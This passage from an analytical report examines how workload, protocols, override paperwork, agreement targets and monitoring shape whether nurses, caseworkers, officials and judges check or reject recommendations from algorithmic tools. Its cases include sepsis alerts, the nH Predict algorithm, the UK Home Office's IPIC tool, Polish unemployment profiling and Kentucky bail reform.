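| 10 | 48 | 52% | 92.2% | 53.9% |

When the nurse follows the recommendations she can't check, a heavy workload can at worst reduce her accuracy to the tool's own 90%. Her checking added 4.2 percentage points, and she loses a share of that gain equal to the share of alerts she skips. The penalty is mild for a tool this accurate. But the hospital is paying for human oversight that has stopped working for a third of the alerts, while overall accuracy barely changes.

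Hospital alerts are rarely right nine times in ten, though. Suppose only 15% are right, about the same as in the ward example in the first section, and the other values stay the same. A nurse who checks every alert now makes the right decision 65.7% of the time. With eight patients, she would be right 48% of the time if she followed the alerts she didn't check, and 72.4% of the time if she dismissed them. But dismissing them would also mean ignoring 36% of the patients who really were deteriorating, instead of 2%. The formula weighs both kinds of error equally, so it can give a nurse with alert fatigue a higher score than one who checks every alert.

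The calculation overstates how well the nurse with five patients would keep up, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they came independently at random, about two hours in five would bring seven or more, and she would fall behind even though she can handle the average load. But the calculation also assumes that a nurse who can't check every alert skips some at random and checks the rest in full. A good nurse would skip the ones she doubted least, or look at each one quickly, and might catch more errors than the table shows.

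If the hospital halved either the number of alerts or the time needed to check each one, the total would fall to 19.2 minutes and eight patients would again be manageable. Removing false alerts also makes the remaining ones more worth checking.

### Tools that add work

A tool can also reduce the nurse's free time. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that hospitals often add a tool without removing any existing work. When the tool marks a patient as high-risk, clinicians must look at the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even if the patient's condition was already obvious. Hospitals may also run several tools from different suppliers, which can produce overlapping alerts or conflicting advice.

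In the example with eight patients, suppose every alert takes one minute to acknowledge, whether or not the nurse checks it. That uses 9.6 of her 25 free minutes and leaves enough time to check only 40% of the alerts, down from 65%. If she still follows the alerts she can't check, the catch rate falls from 0.39 to 0.24 with the same model and the same ward.

Modi notes that some clinicians feel they have to explain more when they ignore the tool than when they follow it. If only disagreement requires a written reason, a rushed person has another incentive to agree.

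Modi argues for redesigning work and relies on other people's studies, so the article can't establish how common these problems are. In one study it cites, by McDonald and colleagues, clinicians who received more alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even where the alerts had become more accurate. These results are self-reported, and busier units may simply produce both more alerts and more exhaustion. Still, they are consistent with the fact that accurate alerts also take time to handle.

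### The rational-inattention model

It seems odd that an accurate tool could make someone work harder. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, explain how this can happen with a model of *rational inattention*, an approach from economics that treats attention as a limited resource which people spend where it pays. A person decides how closely to examine a case, and which evidence to look at, before making a decision. In its simplest form, she chooses the approach that maximises:

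probability of a right decision − λ × information gathered

Models of this kind usually define the information gathered as the average reduction in uncertainty, calculated with the entropy formula from information theory. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily using attention counts against the value of being right. It is higher for someone who is short of time or doing several things at once. The machine's information is accurate but may be incomplete, and the person takes it in without using any attention.

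A person with these aims doesn't investigate when she is already confident enough. For a yes-or-no diagnosis where both kinds of error are equally bad, she investigates only if the probability of disease lies between 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ)) and one minus that value. At λ = 0.5, that range is about 12% to 88%.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A rushed doctor with λ = 0.5 starts from a probability of 10%, which is below her limit, so she treats everyone as healthy. She makes no effort and no false diagnoses, but misses all 100 sick patients. The hospital then introduces a machine that detects, without error, a sign that every sick patient has. It finds the sign in 250 people. The doctor can rule out the disease in the other 750, but each of the 250 has a 40% chance of being ill, so she has to investigate them. She correctly diagnoses 81 of the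 sick patients, misses 19 and wrongly diagnoses 11 healthy people.

With the machine, her errors have dropped from 100 to 30. But she now has to think about a diagnosis she used to guess confidently and without effort, and she diagnoses some healthy people with the disease, which she didn't do before.

For a doctor with more time (λ = 0.25), the lower limit is about 2%, so she would have investigated all 1,000 patients without the machine. With it, she skips 750 of them, and her total effort falls by about 38%, even though each remaining case is harder.

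Boyacı and colleagues reach the same conclusions in general form. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where they did the work, reports in a summary of the research that machine input always improves overall accuracy but can make certain errors, including false positives, more likely. Machine input adds the most effort for people who are under time pressure or multitasking, which is when a manager would be most tempted to bring in a tool to lighten the load. ESMT Berlin also warns of "more misdiagnosed patients" when a disease is rare and time is short. Since overall accuracy always rises in the model, this must refer to healthy patients who are wrongly diagnosed with the disease.

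The model helps to explain why a tool may not save time, but it can't explain automation bias, because the machine's information is never wrong and so there is no bad advice to catch. The model also comes close to assuming the improvement in accuracy, since someone who uses her attention perfectly can't be worse off for receiving accurate information that takes no attention to absorb. Real nurses may not know how reliable the tool is or how common the condition is, and taking in alerts certainly requires some of their attention. Experiments are needed to find out whether they behave like the doctor in the model.

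### Experiments with queues and countdowns

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias. Where they could pool results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26% compared with no advice. If clinicians made the wrong decision in 20% of cases by themselves, they would do so in about 25% with wrong advice. This figure is for wrong advice in general, and researchers would have to vary the workload to measure how much worse the effect becomes under a heavy one.

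Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025), in *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of workload with a queue of simulated customers who wanted to hear a joke. For each customer, participants saw ratings of four jokes and recommended one of eight others. They could click a button to get an algorithm's choice. They earned more if the customer liked the joke, and more again if the customer hadn't waited long. In the high-load version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and participants could see the queue on the screen throughout. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiety?*

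A high load and a better algorithm each made people more willing to take the algorithm's advice. Participants with the better algorithm generally made better recommendations than those with no algorithm, while those with the worse algorithm did slightly worse. The effect of greater reliance therefore depended on how good the algorithm was, as the accuracy formula would predict.

The advice didn't reliably save time. Snyder and colleagues found that participants who had an algorithm's advice served customers faster than those who didn't only when the load was high *and* the algorithm was the better one, although working faster would have earned everyone more money. In the other conditions, people apparently spent the time they might have saved on deciding whether to take the advice. This is a problem for any hospital or agency that cuts staff because it expects a tool to speed up the work.

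In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), participants relied on the algorithm very little overall, and the effect of load grew over time. The researchers attribute this growth to busy participants serving more customers and so having more chances to see how well the algorithm did. Part of the apparent effect of pressure may therefore come from practice. Participants saw the payoff after every joke, but a nurse may never learn whether the alert she closed was right, so she could be under pressure without learning how reliable the alerts are.

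In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half the images and clearly wrong on many of the others.

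The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's estimate moved from the original answer towards the AI's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). Experts relied on the AI more under time pressure, averaging 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small.

However, the experts made the worst kind of mistake equally often with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%, in each condition. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias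 more severe. That may be right, but with 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be used to calculate how often the experts caught the AI's mistakes. Every expert also did the unaided round first, and some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, since people who estimate percentages by eye often give a different answer two weeks later.

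Relying on the AI more didn't make the experts worse overall. Without AI, their average error was 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with the ten-second countdown. With AI, the corresponding errors were 11.7 and 12.2, so experts who had the AI and only ten seconds were closer to the truth on average than experts who had neither the AI nor a time limit. If a tool is more accurate than a rushed person, it makes sense to rely on it in a rush. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly.

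Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown on each image differs from the pressure of a caseload. Pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, and they can spend longer on a difficult slide and less on an easy one, which the countdown prevented. The countdown also lasted for ten images, too few to reproduce the tenth hour of a shift.

Earlier experiments found opposite effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people under time pressure relied more on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. One possible explanation is that reading and judging advice also takes time, so people in a hurry may skip it when they can quickly see the answer themselves.

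Besides workload, people can face performance pressure, which comes from being responsible for the result. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that performance pressure could improve decisions made with AI advice, and noted that most research on people working with AI leaves it out. A nurse on a short-staffed ward faces both pressures, so she has a reason to check recommendations but little time to do it. An experiment that includes only one of these pressures may get the size or even the direction of the effect wrong.

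### Alert fatigue on the job

These experiments are mostly about people who accept too many recommendations. To learn why people stop responding to alerts, researchers have studied staff in hospitals and clinics, who see the same warnings for months.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in the United States to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. If clinicians were overloaded, they would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more alerts with no new information. If they became desensitised, they would respond well to a new alert at first, but less well over time.

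The records gave some support to the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in the same visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the amount of work, measured by the number of visits and patients, made no detectable difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

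This suggests that the number of alerts per patient may matter more than the number of patients, two measures that are treated as interchangeable in the nurse example. It would be unwise to apply this finding to a hospital ward, because these were outpatient clinicians with appointments, and their workloads may not have varied enough to reveal an effect. The alerts also followed fixed rules, and accepting one doesn't mean it was correct. Still, the finding makes it harder to attribute alert fatigue to workload alone. If a clinic showed the same reminder at every visit, clinicians would probably ignore it on quiet days too.

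*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing tools that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. The researchers sorted the nurses into three groups based on their answers: 26.8% tended to trust the AI too much, 41.0% had balanced trust and 32.2% resisted it. So a sizeable number of nurses at the same hospital, with the same tools, were at risk of each kind of mistake.

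Of the factors Clej and colleagues measured, alert fatigue was the most strongly associated with nurses' intention to override. Moral distress, the strain of knowing what is right and being unable to do it, accounted for part of that association. But the survey measured what nurses said they would do in imagined situations, not what they did, and the hospital couldn't supply logs of alerts or overrides to compare with their answers. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools.

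The link between alert fatigue and overriding also comes partly from overlap in the questions. One item in the alert-fatigue scale asked nurses whether they found themselves "dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them". The override scale then asked how likely they were to dismiss an alert in various situations. Nurses who say yes to one will tend to say yes to the other, whatever the cause. Clej and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't establish causes, yet they conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. To show that, they would have needed to compare tools of different quality, or at least count how many false alerts each nurse received.

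Very little of the evidence on workload comes from measuring it in a real workplace. Snyder and colleagues controlled the queue precisely, but the customers were simulated. Rosbach and colleagues tested experts at a computer with a countdown. Clej and colleagues asked real nurses how demanding their shifts felt, but did not record how many patients each nurse had. Ancker and colleagues counted visits and patients, but did not record how many staff were on duty or whether the alerts clinicians rejected were wrong.

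None of these studies compared the catch rate on a fully staffed shift with the rate on a short-staffed one. The fall from 0.6 to 0.39 in the nurse example assumes that checking drops in proportion to the time available. The real fall could be smaller if nurses are good at choosing which alerts to skip, or larger if exhausted nurses also check less carefully. A hospital that already keeps alert logs and rosters could measure it by matching the two by shift and having someone review a sample of cases to find out which alerts were right.

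## What keeps staff from overriding a recommendation they are allowed to reject?

A nurse who has time to check an alert may still follow it when she thinks it is wrong. Her hospital may have a protocol for what happens after an alert, or she may need a doctor's agreement to do anything else. She may have to write a justification only when she disagrees with the tool, and her manager may keep a record of how often she does not follow it. She is still formally allowed to reject the alert, but these rules make that harder, and together they can leave her almost no practical power to do so.

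Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, internal documents and surveys. It shows fairly well how such rules work, but not how often they change a decision.

### Protocols that turn an alert into an order

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a shift a few years ago when he was helping out in the emergency department. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis while Hart was listening to the crew's report. The nurse in charge of the shift told him to put the woman in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

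When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys weren't coping. He warned that she might not be able to get rid of the extra fluid, which could then build up in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused, and the argument grew heated. A doctor who overheard it ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

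A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case, but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment" of its staff. By that description, Hart was free to disagree, but he could do so only by refusing a direct instruction, and the treatment changed only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

The alert may have been right. Scientific American doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis, and people with failing kidneys can get it. Hart objected to the treatment, much as a judge may accept a forecast about a defendant but disagree with the policy attached to it. The software flagged a risk, the protocol called for a treatment, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to give it. An exception for dialysis patients in the protocol would have helped, while a more accurate sepsis model might not have.

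An earlier account in the Manila Bulletin (2025) gives the same details about the flag, the protocol and the dialysis. But both articles appear to rely on Hart's own account, so they don't independently confirm each other, and the charge nurse might tell the story differently. Hart believed he had prevented a life-threatening complication, but we can't tell from one case what the fluids would have done. The case is good evidence of how a protocol can take a decision away from a nurse, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

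### Rules that staff must answer every alert

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid-response team at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said in a statement that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems.

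Both accounts could be true. Kaiser's policy lets nurses disagree with an alert, but not decide beforehand whether it deserves a visit. Given that choice, a nurse might leave the least convincing alert until last, or stay with a patient who worries her more. Under the policy, every visit takes time from someone else's care. That lost time won't appear in the alert log, where every alert has a response.

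If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are much more reliable than those from Epic's first sepsis model, and two visits for each real problem could be a good use of time on many wards. But the estimate is one nurse's impression, and Kaiser's statement included no figure to compare it with.

Hospitals have good reason to require a response to alerts, since an ignored alert may be a missed emergency. The American Medical Association article *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, but clinicians probably confirm alerts fastest when they already believe them,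 and would have treated those patients quickly anyway. Clinicians who dismiss an alert have usually decided that antibiotics can wait. The study supports looking at alerts promptly, but we can't tell from it how much requiring a response would help.

Staff also find it hard to reject an alert that comes without a reason. In 2023, the bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health in California began using the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, who has been a nurse there for 17 years, said its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. A nurse has to work out what a vague alert refers to before she can decide to ignore it, so dismissing it responsibly takes almost as long as acting on it.

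Beebe also represents the nurses' union, whose contract allowed her to demand a formal discussion before the device arrived. The nurses wanted to know how quickly they would have to respond and whether the sensor would work on different body types. She says managers had few clear answers. Managers told the nurses the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, a particular risk for patients on that unit. Beebe objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, and the BioButton measures none of them.

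UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton after about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital found that nurses noticed trouble in very sick patients much faster than the device. UC Davis Health said in a statement that it had piloted the device alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. The employer and the union representative agree on the main point, so this is stronger evidence than Mitchell's estimate. However, neither gave figures, and it isn't clear whether the nurses' objections influenced the decision.

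### Reasons required only for disagreement

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests, reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. The immigration-law website EIN, citing the Guardian, adds that officials must both write an explanation and tick boxes to reject a recommendation.

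An invented example shows how the time needed to reject a recommendation can affect the catch rate. Suppose an official has seven hours to deal with 60 recommendations. She needs six minutes to read each file and decide, plus ten minutes to fill in a form each time she rejects a recommendation. Reading and deciding takes six hours in total, which leaves time for six rejections. If the tool is wrong in 12 cases, she can reject only half of the wrong recommendations, even if she spots all 12. If the form took five minutes, she could reject them all.

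The overloaded nurse in the earlier example didn't have time to find errors. This official has already found them, but the consequences of acting on them deter her, so training her to spot more would make no difference.

Privacy International opposes the tool and has complained about it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. But its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) includes the Home Office's own reference manuals and training guide, which are good evidence of how the department designed the process. These documents don't show how often officials reject a recommendation, or how often they would if accepting and rejecting took equal effort.

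It is also unclear how much accepting a recommendation decides. The Home Office told the regulator, in an account the ICO published in November 2024, that the tool saves staff from searching for the next case or action to consider, leaving more time for casework. By that account, accepting a recommendation starts a review, and an official still has to decide the case. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportation, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office refused to say exactly which decisions the tool covers, arguing that migrants could use the information to cheat. If acceptance only starts a review, the extra form has less effect on the final decision, though it still affects whom the department investigates.

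Written reasons can show developers where a tool goes wrong. But when the department requires reasons only for rejections, it learns nothing about whether officials who accept a recommendation have read the file. It could find out by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

### Sign-offs and targets

In the next case, staff needed someone else's agreement to override the tool and also had a target for staying close to its estimate. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used it to manage care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US public insurance scheme for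 older people.

NaviHealth's case managers collected the medical records, ran the algorithm and recommended whether to keep paying for a patient's stay. A physician reviewer made the final decision. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that seriously ill patients had lost their funding even though case managers had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of the complaints and that it trains reviewers to read all the documents.

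A second opinion can be a useful safeguard if the reviewer looks at the case afresh. Otherwise, the reviewer may reject a correct objection. For example, if a case manager spots 60% of the algorithm's errors but reviewers accept only a quarter of those objections, only 15% of the errors are corrected.

The internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained also set a target for agreement with the algorithm. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted number of days. For 2023, the limit was less than 1%. It applied to the total, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in all for ten patients, their stays had to add up to fewer than 101.

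A target for the total is compatible with clinical judgement across a large company, where patients who recover quickly make up for those who recover slowly, but one case manager has too few patients for this to work. Suppose the algorithm predicts 17 days for everyone and is right on average, while the time patients need varies with a standard deviation of 8 days. A case manager with 27 patients has 459 predicted days, and the 1% target allows her about 4.6 more. By chance alone, the total her patients need will typically differ from the prediction by about 42 days (8 × √27), so she would exceed the limit about 46% of the time even if she made every decision correctly.

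Over a year, with about 580 patients, the case manager would still have a 30% chance of missing the target. A company with 100,000 patients would almost never miss it. The standard deviation is invented, but one of Ross and Herman's sources did have 27 patients, and the estimate for one of those patients was 17 days. Under these assumptions, the target is a reasonable check on the company's overall use of nursing homes, but for an individual case manager it measures luck as much as judgement. If she has been unlucky, she can get back on target only by sending someone home earlier than she thinks right.

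The rule may have tightened less than the change from 3% to 1% suggests. The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, but the 2022 document didn't mention them. If a patient with a 17-day estimate gets worse and goes back to hospital after three days, the case manager gains 14 days to use on other patients, which makes the target easier to meet.

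Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target may not have been the only reason she was fired. Two other former case managers described the pressure anonymously. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that missing it put jobs at risk comes mainly from former employees.

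NaviHealth said that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors would look into why someone missed it, and that it did not apply to the care of individual patients. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors make such decisions using Medicare's criteria. Medical directors may have that formal authority, but the target affects an earlier step, when a case manager decides whether to ask for more days. If she doesn't ask, the medical director may never see the reasons for a longer stay. Several former employees found the algorithm helpful for understanding patients and objected only to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

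The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that the lawsuit had no merit. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a judge let part of the case go ahead and later refused to narrow the range of evidence the company might have to produce. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge largely sided with the families in a dispute over documents (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth must hand over records of how naviHealth trained and assessed employees on the use of nH Predict (STAT, 2026). Those records could establish how managers used the target, but the order is not a ruling on whether the allegations are true.

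### Monitoring and the nurse surveys

An employer can also discourage overrides without setting a target. If a nurse knows her overrides will appear under her name, she may avoid them even when no manager would have objected.

In August 2026, the market-research firm Black Book Research polled 202 nurses about AI in their hospitals. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. In the same poll, 71% said that activities could be traced to individual nurses, 51% said that performance reviews or coaching used data from AI, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions.

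The survey also suggests that monitoring changes what employers can measure. About half of the nurses (52%) had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. A hospital that relies on such reports to find a tool's errors would then find fewer errors and might conclude that the tool was working well.

In a random sample of this size, the 38% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But TechTarget doesn't explain how Black Book chose the nurses, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some of the other 62% may have been unsure whether they felt safe. There is also no comparison with how nurses felt before the tools arrived, and many may have been just as nervous about departing from a paper protocol.

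Union surveys need similar caution. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, mentions that National Nurses United found many of its members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes. The union has an interest in the answer because it opposes the way hospitals have introduced AI, and it campaigns for legal limits on patients per nurse. Its members may still be right about the tools, but the finding is weak evidence about authority to override, because nurses who disagreed with an assessment may have been free to reject it.

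*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a nurse who can't find anyone able to override the system that schedules her shifts. The report then explains that Susan is fictional and that her day combines the experiences of real nurses. Her story may fairly illustrate what nurses said in the focus groups, but it isn't a documented case. For its claim that nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible for a tool's errors, the report cites the union's survey and an article in *Scientific American*, so treating the union, the magazine and the institute as three independent sources would count some of the evidence twice.

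### What a low override rate can show

In 2014, Polish job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups by how close they were to finding work. It used 24 pieces of information, and a person's group determined what help they could apply for. The third group, about a third of the total, had very few options. Clerks were supposed to have the final say, but they changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Clerks usually lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

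Polish labour offices had 863 clients for each career counsellor in 2014, according to the OECD. A counsellor working about 1,700 hours a year could spend about two of them on each client if she did nothing else. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) says that the rules also made it difficult to change someone's category, and that the government treated the scoring method as confidential until a court ruled against it. It is hard to argue that a score is wrong without knowing how it was calculated.

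Clerks might override only 1% of recommendations because they have no real authority to reject them, or because the tool is excellent. The table compares two imaginary offices, each with 1,000 cases and ten overrides.

| | Office with an accurate tool | Office with a poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 990 | 800 |
| Correct recommendations that staff reject | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff reject | 9 of 10 | 6 of 200 |
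| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| Final decisions that are right | 99.8% | 80.2% |

Staff in the first office rarely override because they rarely need to, while staff in the second let almost every error through. If the tool's error rate is known, dividing the override rate by it gives the largest share of errors that staff could have caught. For example, if the Polish algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong group, clerks who changed 1% of results caught at most 10% of its errors.

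A very low catch rate doesn't show that staff lacked authority, because they may not have noticed the errors or may have trusted the computer too much. In Poland, the reasons clerks gave for leaving results alone are more informative than the 1% figure. There is also some evidence that the tool wasn't very good. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of job-centre staff in an official evaluation called it useless in their daily work, though AlgorithmWatch gives 44% as the share of job centres. Staff can find an accurate tool useless, but it is hard to believe that this one was right 99% of the time.

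The recorded override rate could also be too low. HIIG reports that many clerks treated the algorithm's result as final, others made it part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. Clerks had to match people's interview answers to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk could change the result by picking a more convenient option, and the records would show no override.

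This evidence comes from fewer sources than it seems to. Jędrzej Niklas wrote both the AlgorithmWatch and HIIG articles and co-wrote the report that much of this work draws on. The Panoptykon Foundation, which published that report and campaigned against the algorithm, says that it used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. That is a reasonable basis for describing how clerks behaved, but not for calculating how many more recommendations they would have overridden if they had not feared their supervisors. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, studied the same algorithm and found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. She notes that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of people's thinking. Training clerks to resist automation bias addresses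 those limits, but it would do little to reduce their fear of supervisors.

Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The court did not base its ruling on the clerks' lack of authority.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which can reveal more than override rates. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it put too much weight on past events and particular risk factors. These workers could disagree openly and give reasons, so staff with a formal right to override can sometimes exercise it in practice.

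### Why employers limit discretion

The Polish labour ministry wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions. This is a fair aim, since two people in the same situation should get the same help whichever clerk they see. The ministry had some reason to worry, because some clerks adjusted profiles to please applicants, which could give people who argue well more help than those who need it most.

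UnitedHealth had a financial interest in shorter stays, but Ross and Herman acknowledge that for decades some nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. One former care coordinator at naviHealth supported the algorithm because most patients want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

In an emergency department, a protocol protects patients from staff who don't recognise the danger. Hart had years of experience and a specific reason for refusing to give fluids. Another nurse might refuse because she had misjudged the patient, and the delay could be fatal. The hospital has to write one rule for both nurses, and the charge nurse may have only seconds to decide which case she is dealing with.

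Making overrides harder or riskier can also make them more accurate. An official with a slight doubt probably won't fill in a ten-minute form, while one who is sure of a serious mistake may, so the remaining overrides would be right more often. But the form also deters people with good reasons who are behind with their work, and fear of dismissal deters those who most need the job, even though neither group is more likely to be wrong.

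In the accuracy formula, a decision made without overrides is right with probability a, the tool's own accuracy. Allowing overrides adds (1 − a)c to that probability and subtracts aw, so a ban improves accuracy only if more than half of all overrides are wrong. This comparison counts every mistake as equally harmful. If giving fluids to a dialysis patient could kill her and a few minutes' delay would do little damage, a hospital should let nurses override the tool even if most of their overrides are mistaken. If delay is the greater danger, the hospital has a case for a ban even if most overrides are sound.

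An employer needs to know how often its tool and its staff are each right before deciding how much discretion to allow. NaviHealth told case managers to stay within 1% of nH Predict's estimates, but Ross and Herman found that the company had published no scientific study of how well the algorithm performed in practice.

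## How does a recommendation shift blame, and with it the decision?

Even when no employer penalises overrides, staff may follow a recommendation that gives them no new information. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, people may blame her, but she can point to an official recommendation if there was one for release. Because she expects less blame for that mistake, she may release more people without changing her mind about how dangerous any of them is.

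A recommendation's effect on decisions is hard to test because most tools introduce it together with a prediction, and either could cause a change. Kentucky, however, introduced the two separately.

### Kentucky's bail reform

After an arrest, a judge in Kentucky decides whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the example of Keith White, who couldn't pay $7,500 bail in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail.

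*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges made these decisions between 2011 and 2013. A court officer interviewed the defendant and added up points for 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who heard about the defendant and the alleged offence and decided within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the points.

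In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. Judges kept full formal authority. To override the recommendation, they only had to give the officer a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough.

The legislature's decision to recommend release for scores below 14 was a policy choice, not a finding about who was dangerous. Nine in ten cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

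### The two comparisons

Albright used the records of more than 130,000 cases, first to compare decisions before and after the reform. After the reform, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, a relative increase of roughly 50%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, so a general change in how judges treated everyone is unlikely to explain the increase.

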